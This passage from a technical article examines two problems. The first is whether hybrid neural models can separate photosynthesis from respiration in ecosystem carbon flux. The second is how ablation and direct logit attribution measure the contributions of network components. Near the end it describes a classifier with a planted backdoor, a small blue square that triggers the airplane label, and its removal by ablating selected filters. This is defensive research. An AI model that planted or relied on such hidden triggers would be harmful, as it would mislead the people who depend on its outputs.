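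Ten copies trained from random starts nearly agreed on transpiration's share of the total, with a spread of only 0.031. The researchers then trained ten copies side by side with an added objective that pushed each copy's average transpiration away from that of its nearest neighbours. At each step they removed the part of the push that would, to a first approximation, have changed the fit to the observations, and limited the size of the rest. The spread grew to 0.491. All ten copies still had a lower test error than the worst copy trained without the added objective, and the median error fell slightly, from 1.92 to 1.88.

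Random starts therefore show where training tends to end up, which may be only a small part of what the data allow. Gikalo and colleagues regard even 0.491 as a lower bound, because the push acts only between neighbours. But they tested only one model and one quantity, and evidence from outside the training set might rule out some of the more extreme copies. The experiment shows how much this model's observations leave undetermined, and hydrologists as a whole may be less uncertain than that.

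### Different inputs for different parts

One remedy is to restrict what each branch can compute. A shift goes unnoticed only if it is the same in both branches, and a respiration branch that never receives sunlight data cannot produce a shift that depends on sunlight alone. In the network of Tramontana and colleagues, both branches receive air temperature, soil moisture and wind, so a shift that depends only on these can still go unnoticed.

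Separate inputs may not be enough to identify the branches' contributions if the inputs are correlated. For example, only the respiration branch receives soil temperature, but soil temperature varies with sunlight and season, and the photosynthesis branch has inputs for both. Additive networks, which compute a separate function of each input and add the results, have the same weakness. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the data, 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ give the same predictions but opposite rankings of the inputs' importance. If the inputs are only similar, the predictions differ slightly, and noise can hide the difference.

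Leaving an input out of a branch also means assuming something about the ecosystem. If daylight changes how much plants respire, a respiration branch without light cannot represent the change, and the photosynthesis branch will tend to fit it instead. Cohrs and colleagues point out that choosing the inputs that predict best is sensible when prediction is the only goal, but in a hybrid model it can bias a parameter or change its meaning.

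### Hours when one part is zero

Photosynthesis stops in the dark, so at night NEE equals respiration and the tower measures one of the parts directly. Both two-branch networks use this by forcing photosynthesis to zero at night. Glauch and colleagues explain that their network can then adjust its estimates of daytime respiration only as far as it can without making its night-time predictions worse.

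Photosynthesis must be zero at night, which constrains the shift h strongly but not completely. h must be zero at night too, so if it depends only on temperature and soil moisture, it must be zero for every combination of the two that occurs at night. It can still take any value on hot, dry afternoons whose combination of temperature and soil moisture never occurs at night, which may be one reason why Zhan and colleagues' runs differed most in extreme conditions.

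The standard night-time method, which predates these networks, relies on the same fact. It fits a curve of respiration against temperature to the night-time data, extends the curve to the day, and calculates photosynthesis as daytime respiration minus NEE. Any error in the extended curve causes an equal error in the photosynthesis estimate. Suppose respiration is 4 on a night at 10 °C and NEE is −6 the next day at 20 °C. With a Q₁₀ of 1.5, daytime respiration is 6 and photosynthesis is 12. With a Q₁₀ of 2, they are 8 and 14.

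Glauch and colleagues list several reasons to doubt the extension. Night air is often too still for reliable measurements, so towers may record too little respiration. Respiration depends on moisture as well as temperature, and plants and microbes may respond differently by day. The area a tower measures also changes with the wind and the stability of the air. At Sorø in Denmark, this area differed between day and night, so night-time respiration and daytime NEE can come from partly different patches of land.

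The standard daytime method avoids some of these problems by fitting two curves to daytime NEE at once, a light curve for photosynthesis and a temperature curve for respiration. This brings back the original difficulty, because an error in one curve can offset an error in the other while the sum still fits well.

Glauch and colleagues also add two penalties to their training loss, one for photosynthesis above 40 at any point on the map and one for a large, lasting imbalance between photosynthesis and respiration. Such penalties exclude implausible splits, but they are far too loose to distinguish 10 from 13.

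### Double machine learning

Cohrs and colleagues adapt a method from econometrics, double machine learning, which estimates the effect of one variable while accounting for others. For respiration, they start from the logarithmic form of the Q₁₀ formula:

log(respiration) = log B(X) + log Q₁₀ · (T − T_ref)/10

Here X stands for the variables that influence the base, such as the season, and does not include temperature. The estimate then takes four steps:

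1. Train a model to predict log respiration from X.
2. Train another model to predict (T − T_ref)/10 from X.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, which leaves two sets of residuals.
4. Fit a straight line through the origin to the respiration residuals plotted against the temperature residuals. Its slope is log Q₁₀.

To avoid overfitting, steps 1 and 2 use one subset of the data and step 4 uses another. The subsets then swap roles so that no data are wasted.

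The slope between the residuals comes from hours that are alike in X but differ in temperature. Suppose that at some point in the year the expected temperature is 10 °C and the expected log respiration is 1, but one day it is 20 °C and log respiration is 1.405. The temperature residual is 1, in units of 10 °C, and the log respiration residual is 0.405. The slope is therefore 0.405, and Q₁₀ is e^0.405, or about 1.5. If the season predicted temperature perfectly, every temperature residual would be zero and there would be no way to estimate the slope.

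Moderate errors in the first two steps do little harm, because they enter the estimate only multiplied together. This was visible in the synthetic test, where double machine learning approached 1.5 with less data than end-to-end training, and dropout hardly affected it. But end-to-end training also gave the right value in large samples once temperature was no longer an input to the base, so removing that input accounts for much of the improvement. On the real data from Neustift, double machine learning gave a Q₁₀ of about 1.4, close to an earlier published estimate of 1.41 ± 0.1. The match is encouraging, but the earlier figure is also a statistical estimate, so this is weaker evidence than a match with a measured part would be.

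The method resolves the ambiguity by assuming that temperature causes all the variation in respiration that goes with it once X is held constant. If the true base also responded directly to temperature, the method would count that response as part of Q₁₀. The result also depends on measuring every variable that influences both temperature and respiration. Cohrs and colleagues therefore ask modellers to draw the assumed causes and effects explicitly, which at least lets other scientists dispute them.

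To split NEE, they apply the same steps to sunlight instead of temperature. Photosynthesis becomes the direct effect of light on NEE, and respiration is what remains. By this definition, any direct effect of light on respiration counts as photosynthesis. In a synthetic test with noise-free data for the 36 sites, the median R² between the estimated and true values (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.997 for photosynthesis and 0.940 for respiration. At the highest noise level, the values fell to 0.922 and 0.751, while the R² for the noise-free NEE was still 0.937. The total can therefore fit well even when the estimate of the smaller part is much poorer. The simulated photosynthesis was strictly proportional to light, as the method assumed, so the test does not show how well the method works when that assumption fails.

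### A second measured signal

A measurement that depends on one part but not the other can add information that NEE lacks. Leaves in sunlight give off a faint glow, called solar-induced fluorescence, which normally rises and falls with photosynthesis. Zhan and colleagues added a second term to the training loss so that their network also had to predict fluorescence from its own estimate of photosynthesis. Cohrs and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between runs.

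Which errors such a signal can reveal depends on how the model relates it to the component. Suppose that photosynthesis is 10 in one half hour and 20 in another, and that fluorescence is 1 and then 2. A network that adds 3 to photosynthesis both times gets 13 and 23. If the model requires fluorescence to be proportional to photosynthesis, these values don't fit, because the second is not twice the first. But if the network can learn any rising curve, it can map 13 to 1 and 23 to 2 and fit perfectly. A network that doubles the true values to 20 and 40 fits even the proportional model, unless the constant of proportionality is known. The runs disagreed most in extreme conditions, where the signal may also be least reliable, because the link between fluorescence and photosynthesis is established for normal conditions.

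Other researchers measure carbonyl sulfide, a trace gas that leaves absorb along with carbon dioxide, or the heavier carbon isotope ¹³C. In 2020, Tramontana and colleagues called both approaches promising but noted that they needed expensive instruments, had been tried at few sites and still gave very uncertain results. Both also rely on assumptions, because a formula has to convert the second signal into photosynthesis. An estimate from carbonyl sulfide therefore doesn't measure photosynthesis directly, though it is a more independent check than another way of splitting NEE.

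### How far the methods agree

The 36 sites had no measured photosynthesis or respiration, so Cohrs and colleagues compared methods with one another. The table gives the median agreement between Tramontana's network and double machine learning. The typical difference is the root-mean-square difference.

| Flux | R² | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| NEE | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| Photosynthesis | 0.95 | 1.32 |
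| Respiration | 0.63 | 0.99 |

By R², the methods agree well on NEE and photosynthesis but much less on respiration. The typical differences between methods show that this is partly an effect of scale. R² measures disagreement relative to how much a flux varies, and respiration varies less than photosynthesis, so a similar disagreement lowers its R² more. Two methods that gave exactly the same NEE would disagree about photosynthesis by exactly as much as about respiration. A high R² for photosynthesis is therefore poor evidence that a method has split NEE correctly.

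The problem is clearer in the daily cycle. Tramontana and colleagues compared their network's respiration estimates with those from the standard night-time and daytime methods, and found median R² values of 0.87 and 0.73 respectively. When they removed each day's average, these fell to 0.24 and 0.21, so most of the agreement came from differences between days. The two standard methods still had an R² of 0.68 with each other, but both calculate respiration from air temperature with the same equation, which would make their daily cycles similar even if the equation is wrong.

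Tramontana and colleagues also compared all three methods on simulated data, where the parts were known. They used a detailed model of a plant canopy to generate NEE together with the photosynthesis and respiration behind it, then gave each method the simulated NEE. All three recovered the parts fairly accurately but underestimated both, by 0.2 to 0.45 on average. An equal underestimate of both cancels out in NEE, so neither the fit to the total nor the agreement between methods would have revealed it. The network disagreed with the two standard methods about when respiration peaked, and its peak was closer to the correct time of day.

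The methods are not independent. They start from the same NEE measurements, and Cohrs and colleagues fit a light curve modelled on the standard daytime method before they apply double machine learning. They therefore expected their results to resemble the daytime method's.

A rougher check is whether the estimates fit known biology. Rain on dry soil should stimulate microbes and cause a sudden burst of respiration. In July 2010, rain fell on a grassland at Santa Rita in Arizona after two dry months. Both machine-learning methods showed a burst, while the standard methods, which fit their curves over several days, missed it. But the two machine-learning methods gave different sizes for the burst, and no measurement of respiration was available to decide between them.

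Estimates of the parts can later be mistaken for measurements. In *CarbonSense*, Fortier, Richter and colleagues (2024) offer a dataset from 385 sites with photosynthesis and respiration as training targets alongside NEE, though they state clearly that both are derived from NEE. In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) include photosynthesis among the three quantities that models must predict in their benchmark. A model that scores well on such a target has learned to reproduce a partitioning method's output, including its errors. Tramontana and colleagues describe a similar circularity in ecosystem modelling, where scientists test models against estimated fluxes that may come from the same equations the models use.

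## Why can a component's direct share differ from the effect of removing it?

The two-branch networks are hard to check because many different combinations of parts fit the same total. A trained transformer doesn't have this problem, because its weights are fixed and an analyst can read every component's contribution to a logit from a single run. But ablating a component often lowers the logit by much less than the component contributed, and sometimes raises it.

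### Direct logit attribution in numbers

Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of each component's output vector with d, the direction that favours the right answer over the wrong one, and divides the result by σ, the factor in the final normalisation. Suppose that the stream holds only two numbers and d is (1, 2). The embedding adds (1, 1), a head adds (2, 4) and an MLP layer adds (−2, 2), so the final stream is (1, 7). Some models normalise by the root mean square, which makes σ = √((1 + 49)/2) = 5 here. The three dot products are 3, 10 and 2, so the direct shares are 0.6, 2 and 0.4. They add up to 3, the logit difference.

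Removing the head and leaving the other two vectors unchanged makes the stream (−1, 3), whose dot product with d is 5. If σ stays at 5, the logit difference is 1, a drop of 2, which matches the head's share. But the model recalculates σ, which falls to about 2.24, so the logit difference is 2.24 and the drop is only 0.76. The effect is exaggerated because this stream has so few contributors, but the example shows that the shares are exact only for the run that produced them.

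*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses the shares to rank heads but does not assume that they add up to the effect of an intervention, because the normalisation and the later components can both respond nonlinearly.

### A writer and an eraser

Later components can make the two measures differ even if σ never changes. Suppose a network starts from a base of 2. A component called the writer adds 3, and a later component, the eraser, reads the writer's output and adds its negative, −3.

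| Run | Base | Writer | Eraser | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Writer ablated | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Writer ablated, eraser held at −3 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Eraser ablated | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The writer's direct share is 3, which matches the drop from 2 to −1 when the eraser's output is held fixed. The writer's ablation effect is 0, because the eraser has nothing left to cancel. Both numbers are correct, and the shares of 2, 3 and −3 add up to the output of 2.

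The backup component in the earlier toy network also keeps the output unchanged when an analyst ablates the component before it. In the intact run, however, the backup has a share of 0, while the eraser has a share of −3. McGrath and colleagues present these two arrangements as the simplest ways in which direct and ablation effects can differ.

Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components of a transformer may erase what earlier ones wrote to the residual stream, because the stream has far fewer dimensions than the transformer has neurons and head outputs, so space must be freed for other components. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of this erasure in a small language model with four layers and eight heads per layer. They measured how much of a vector b is present in a vector a with the projection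 ratio, (a · b)/‖b‖². This is 1 if a contains all of b and 0 if it contains none.

After one head in the first layer (layer 0) wrote its output to the stream, the ratio between the stream and that output was about 1. It stayed there until the attention heads of layer 2 ran, then dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed 90.7% of the layer 0 head's output in the median case.

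Two components can oppose each other without either one reading the other's output, so opposite directions alone would not prove erasure. Large opposing shares are common. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that across 18 models the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. To test whether the erasure depended on reading the first head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the values that the six later heads read, and left it in the stream for every other component. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure did depend on reading the first head.

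They then compared direct shares of the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, using 30 samples of training text. For the six later heads, they counted only the output that came from reading the first head. The share from this output had a correlation of −0.70 with the first head's share and, on average, cancelled about 61% of it.

For their adversarial examples, the researchers looked for words whose unembedding vectors happened to align with the first head's output, and wrote four prompts for which the model's top prediction was one of these words. One prompt described something in a cupboard, either on the top or the "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the head a substantial share in favour of "bottom" over "top". The share hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. The same happened with the other three prompts.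 Four other heads with high shares lost much of theirs in the same test.

The first head therefore pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text, rather than using the cupboard sentence to choose it. This push could still affect the output if later heads don't fully cancel it. The test also covered only one head in one small model, with prompts chosen to be misleading. The researchers advise averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which would cancel most of a constant push like this one.

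### Self-repair as a measured gap

Researchers use the term "self-repair" when later components offset part of the loss from an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the writer-eraser network, it is 0 − (−3) = 3. If ablating a component with a positive share lowers the logit by more than that share, self-repair is negative, and Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage instead. Self-repair measures the gap between the share and the effect of ablation, whatever the cause, so an eraser that stops subtracting 3 and a backup that starts adding 3 give the same value.

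Wang and colleagues had already seen backup heads in GPT-2 small, and suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts. After each ablation, they recalculated every layer's direct effect on the originally predicted word.

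For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need. Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair.

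The compensation came from two sources. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lowered the predicted word's logit also lowered it less, much as the eraser does in the toy network. This second source became more important with depth, and by layer 23 it supplied almost all of the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda tested whether the pattern held for single heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B, an openly available language model, on a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data, and then tested other model families. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average. On individual tokens the amount varied widely, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect. For some heads with substantial direct effects, those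 effects had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation.

### Repair without any component responding

Part of the gap comes from the final normalisation. If a head in the last layer has no components after it, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · change in direct effect

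where σ′ is the normalisation factor after the ablation. Let the logit be 10, the head's direct effect 0.5 and σ/σ′ 1.02. The change is then 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so self-repair is 0.19 even though no other component has changed its output.

The formula produces self-repair because ablation usually shortens the residual stream. A head that strongly increases the right word's score often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the sum. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, σ fell in 91% of resample ablations, 99% of mean ablations and every zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They call this figure a rough indication because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to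 get a usable average.

Another part of the compensation comes from a few neurons. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40% of cases examined. Such neurons often had a negative direct effect that weakened after the ablation, so they were acting as erasers. Which neurons responded most also varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

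Since rescaling affects all the logits, Oskin advises measuring the margin between the right word's logit and its strongest competitor's, instead of the right word's logit alone. In some models, the two measures differed on whether an ablation helped or hurt in up to 45% of cases. Using the margin reduces the effect of rescaling but doesn't eliminate it. If logits of 12 and 9 both grow by 2%, the first rises by 0.24 and the margin by 0.06.

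Oskin also removed several of the most important components at once from a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, where each component was a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Removing the top 4, 16 and 64 lowered the predicted word's logit by 42%, 50% and 47% of their summed shares. He attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, but the figures are in raw logits, so they also include any effect of rescaling.

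### Dividing up the gap

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give an exact account of the gap for the Mary-and-John task. They ablate heads that copy the right name to the output, and call the sum of these heads' direct shares the deficit, D. The fall in the logit difference is then

H = D − R − B − N

R is the change in contribution from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. B is the net change from all the other heads and MLP layers, and N is the part due to the final normalisation. When the team ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so.

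An identity like this always balances, so it can't prove that the changes in R and B caused the repair. To test whether they did, the researchers ablated heads with a deficit of about 0.8 in Pythia models of different sizes, and held selected later heads at their intact outputs so that they couldn't respond. All values are in logits, and a negative fall is a rise.

| Model size (parameters) | Deficit | Fall, all later heads free | Fall, backup heads held | Fall, backup and suppression heads held |
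|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ablating heads with a combined share of 0.80 slightly improved the answer. When both groups of later heads were held fixed, the output fell by nearly the full deficit, so their responses to the ablation had caused most of the repair. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, holding them fixed made the output fall by much more than the deficit. The fixed outputs also affect later components, so holding these heads fixed does not simply restore the direct effect.

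Components with the same direct share can therefore have very different ablation effects in models trained on the same data. One reason is that the smallest model has more suppression for an ablation to remove, since its copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact run, compared with 0.2 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues studied only one trained model of each size, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the variation. They also used only one family of sentence templates.

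### Ablations as doses

An ordinary ablation experiment measures a later component twice, once in the intact model and once after the ablation. For example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that a backup head in GPT-2 small has a direct share of +0.07 in the intact model and +0.21 once the main name-copying heads are gone. The backup might switch on when those heads fail, or it might always respond in proportion to their signal. Two measurements aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A third, taken at half the signal, could help, because a proportional response would give 0.14, while a switch might still give 0.07.

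Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

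λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

The dose is +1 when the neuron keeps its own value and −1 when it takes its partner's value. It is 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron carries no information about which statement is true. Suppose that the neuron's own value a is 6 and its partner's value a′ is 2, so the midpoint m is 4. Zero ablation sets v to 0, which gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2. This pushes the neuron well past the value for the opposite statement instead of only removing the signal.

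Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose for a single pair can be far from 0. For example, if the average activation is 4 and a pair has activations of 5.2 and 4.8, the dose is −5. Resample ablation from a similar balanced set gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the random replacement comes from a statement of the same kind. In all three cases, the data determine the dose, which differs from prompt to prompt.

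At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or other direction in the weights supported the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner prompt, where the core received the mirror-image dose, and recorded the fall in the margin between the answers. This is an ablation effect inside an already altered model, so it includes routes through still later components. They propose that it follows a straight line:

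E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and the slope γ is the strength of the coupling to the core. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, both fitted values are close to −0.4. Its contribution is then −0.8 in the intact model, −0.4 at a dose of 0 and 0 at a dose of −1. Someone who saw only the first two values would report that the neuron had repaired 0.4 of the damage. The fitted line implies that the neuron already opposed the core in the intact model, and that this opposition weakened as the core's signal fell. Ahmad and colleagues call directions with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays.

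They fitted the line at doses of +1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Without refitting the lines, they then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines predicted most of the variation at these new doses, with a held-out R² ranging from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John task, using two name-copying heads as the core. Wang and colleagues had already identified the circuit, so the researchers did not choose the components themselves. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. A known copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Two others barely responded. The last had a curved response, which became almost straight when the researchers included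 the copy-suppression head in the intervention, so the curve had come from that intermediate head.

### One mechanism or several?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, a coupling that exists before any ablation. This contradicts Rushing and Nanda's conclusion and would explain some of the noise they found, because even a perfectly regular component appears erratic when the dose is uncontrolled. For the Mistral neuron, a resample ablation would show no repair if the dose happened to be +1, but a repair of 0.8 if it were −1.

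But the evidence for the law is narrower than the claim, since it comes mainly from one task, read at one word position, and from directions selected because the words they promote or suppress relate to truth or falsity. The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Below −1 the response usually levels off, and zero ablation can easily amount to a dose in that range. The held-out doses also lie between the fitted ones, so they test smoothness more than linearity. Ahmad and colleagues report that a quadratic curve, or interpolation between neighbouring measurements, predicted the held-out values more accurately than the line. Although the curvature was small, this means the experiment supports a gradual response but not this formula in particular.

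Self-repair as Rushing and Nanda measured it has at least one cause that the coupling law doesn't cover, which is rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons they examined for this. However, their intervention swaps one natural value for another within the valid range, which need not shorten the stream as deletion does, and they accept that rescaling is real in deletion experiments.

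A regular response can also arise through more than one path. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ablated heads' output only from the input to selected later heads in Pythia-410M, the backup heads no longer increased their contribution, so they must have been responding to changes elsewhere in the network. A straight line can describe the size of such a response without identifying the path that produced it, and Ahmad and colleagues leave that path an open question. Their results are good evidence that many apparent repairs are ongoing couplings, but it is too early to say that all of them are.

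### What a mismatch can diagnose

Tracing which components produced an answer in a particular run requires the direct share, while deciding which heads to prune requires the ablation effect. If the two differ, how they differ suggests what to measure next.

| Direct share | Fall after ablation | Possible reasons | Useful next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | An eraser, a backup or rescaling | Later components' shares before and after the ablation, with σ fixed and with σ free |
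| Small | Large | Later components depend on this one, or the replacement value disrupts them | The same ablation with later components held at their intact outputs, and with another replacement value |
| Positive | Negative (the output rises) | The later response exceeds the lost share, or rescaling raises every logit | The margin as well as the logit, and several doses |

The heads in GPT-2 small that discard the duplicated name fit the second row because they work by changing where other heads attend. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in early layers, which had almost no direct effect but a large effect when ablated.

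A component's direct share can equal the effect of removing it even when the ablation changes what later components contribute. Suppose a head directly adds 3 to the output, and two later components depend on its output, one adding 1 and the other subtracting 1. Ablating the head removes all three contributions, so the output falls by 3, the same as the head's direct share.

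## Does the attribution predict ablations it was not fitted to?

A set of ablation scores implies a prediction for every possible ablation, including those nobody has run. An analyst can therefore test the scores by ablating new random sets of components and comparing each measured output with the prediction, which is b plus the sum of the scores of the components left on. Shah and colleagues based both their method, COAR, and their main test of it on this comparison.

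### How COAR works

For each example, COAR (component attribution via regression) ablates many random, equal-sized sets of components by setting their weights to zero, and records the output each time. It then uses least squares to find the constant and the scores that best predict those outputs. For a classifier, the output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the network is right.

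Shah and colleagues applied it to three image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger dataset with a thousand classes.

| Network | Components | Share ablated in each run | Runs per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 convolution filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 convolution filters | 5% | 100,000 |
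| Vision transformer on ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

The shares are small because a heavily ablated network no longer resembles the original. Zeroing 15% of the filters caused a large drop in accuracy in both ResNets.

The researchers drew new random sets of components to ablate, calculated the correlation between predicted and measured outputs for each example, and averaged the correlations over examples. With 5% of the ImageNet ResNet-50's components ablated, COAR reached an average correlation of 0.65, while leave-one-out, the best of four alternatives, reached 0.34. A correlation of 0.65 means the predictions account for about 42% of the variance in the outputs, compared with about 12% for a correlation of 0.34.

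Leave-one-out is at a disadvantage in this test because it measures each filter's effect with all the others on, whereas the test turns off 1,136 filters at once. COAR measures each filter's effect under the same conditions as the test. It also used over four times as many runs, although it still did better than leave-one-out with only a fifth of them, or 20,000. Because that is fewer than the 22,720 scores being fitted, infinitely many sets of scores fit those runs equally well. A close fit to the runs is therefore no evidence for the scores, which can only be tested on new ablations.

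The results for language models were similar or better. For GPT-2, Shah and colleagues divided the network into 64,512 weight vectors and fitted the scores with 2.5% of them ablated. The average correlation on short stories was 0.85 when 2.5% of the vectors were ablated, 0.89 at 1% and 0.83 at 5%. For Phi-2, a Microsoft model, the average correlation on yes-or-no questions was 0.66 at 2.5% and 0.58 at 5%.

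### A high correlation with wrong scores

The two redundant components described earlier together output 10 unless both are off. Fitting the same regression to all four on/off states gives each component a score of 5, with a constant of 2.5.

| Components on | Actual output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 12.5 |
| A only | 10 | 7.5 |
| B only | 10 | 7.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 2.5 |

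The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.82, which is higher than COAR's average on the ImageNet ResNet-50. But the predicted drop for a single ablation is still 5 instead of 0.

Correlation also ignores scale. If we multiply both scores by 10, the correlation stays at 0.82, although the predicted drop from ablating one component is now 50. A calibration check would catch this by fitting a straight line to actual against predicted outputs and testing whether its slope is 1, meaning that a predicted difference of 5 goes with an actual difference of 5 on average. The slope is 1 for the original scores and 0.1 for the inflated ones. But the original scores pass this check despite being wrong about every ablation of a single component. An analyst who cares about single components has to ablate them one at a time and compare each drop with its score.

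COAR has a further ambiguity because every run used for fitting ablates the same number of components. Suppose a network has ten components and each run ablates exactly one. Adding 1 to every score raises each prediction by 9, and subtracting 9 from the constant cancels the change. The runs can therefore determine the differences between scores but not their average, which depends on some other rule in the software, such as a preference for small scores. If the test sets all ablate two components, the same change lowers every prediction by 1, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

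Shah and colleagues interpret each score as an estimate of the effect of ablating that component, which requires the average score to be right as well as the differences between scores. Ablating sets of different sizes during fitting would remove the ambiguity in the average. Reporting the typical error in logits alongside the correlation would show whether the predictions are at the right level.

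### The share ablated changes the scores

The redundant components got scores of 5 because each was off in half of the runs. Suppose instead that each run turns off each component independently with probability α. Ablating A lowers the output by 10 if B is off and by 0 if B is on. The average effect is therefore 10α, which is also the best-fitting score.

| α | Score of each component | Correlation | Predicted drop after ablating both (actual drop 10) |
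|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.82 | 10 |

As α approaches zero, the scores approach those of leave-one-out. At α = 50%, they equal the Banzhaf scores. With a small α, the scores predict single ablations almost correctly but barely reflect that the network needs at least one of the two components.

This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' results on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Scores fitted with 5% of the filters ablated predicted small ablations better, and scores fitted with 10% ablated predicted large ones better. On CIFAR-10, where they fitted the scores with 10% ablated, the correlation fell from 0.74 at 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. The decline is gentle, but 15% is still close to the share used for fitting.

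Random sets can also miss the combinations that matter most. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small changed the Mary-and-John margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A random tenth of the model's 144 heads would include all three main heads about once in 1,300 draws, so a test on random sets would hardly ever include this case.

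The paper's own method ablates the main heads first and then measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining head has grown. Given one known backup and one other head, it ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablations in the intact model. But the analyst must already know which heads to remove first. When the method started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, it ranked the backups no better than chance.

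### Is the test circular?

COAR fits its scores to the results of random ablations, and the test measures how well those scores predict the results of new random ablations. Accurate predictions show that the regression hasn't merely memorised its data, but not that the scores describe how the network normally works. If zeroing many filters pushes the later layers into states that no image produces, COAR will learn to predict the network's behaviour in those states. Shah and colleagues accept this, and define their goal as predicting the effects of the chosen kind of ablation.

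The best reply to the objection is evidence from interventions that differ from those used in fitting. In one such test, the researchers fitted a second set of scores for the CIFAR-10 network by halving the activations of the chosen filters instead of zeroing the filters. These scores were similar to the original ones and also predicted the results of zeroing. But this is a mild test, because halving moves an activation in the same direction as zeroing, only less far. Predicting the effect of replacing a filter's activation with its value on another image would be harder.

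Editing the network is a more demanding test. Shah and colleagues aim to change a network's behaviour on target examples but not on a reference group. They compare each component's average score in the two groups, using a t-test to allow for variation between examples, and then ablate the components with the most extreme differences.

The researchers tried this on a ResNet-18 with a planted backdoor. Half of the airplane images in its training set, a version of CIFAR-10, had a small blue square in the corner, so the network learned to associate the square with airplanes. Adding the square to test images reduced its accuracy from 89% to 37%. The researchers compared the scores on ten pairs of images with and without the square, and used the comparison to choose 25 filters, about 1% of the total, to ablate. Accuracy on images with the square rose to 84%, while accuracy on ordinary images changed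 by no more than 1 percentage point.

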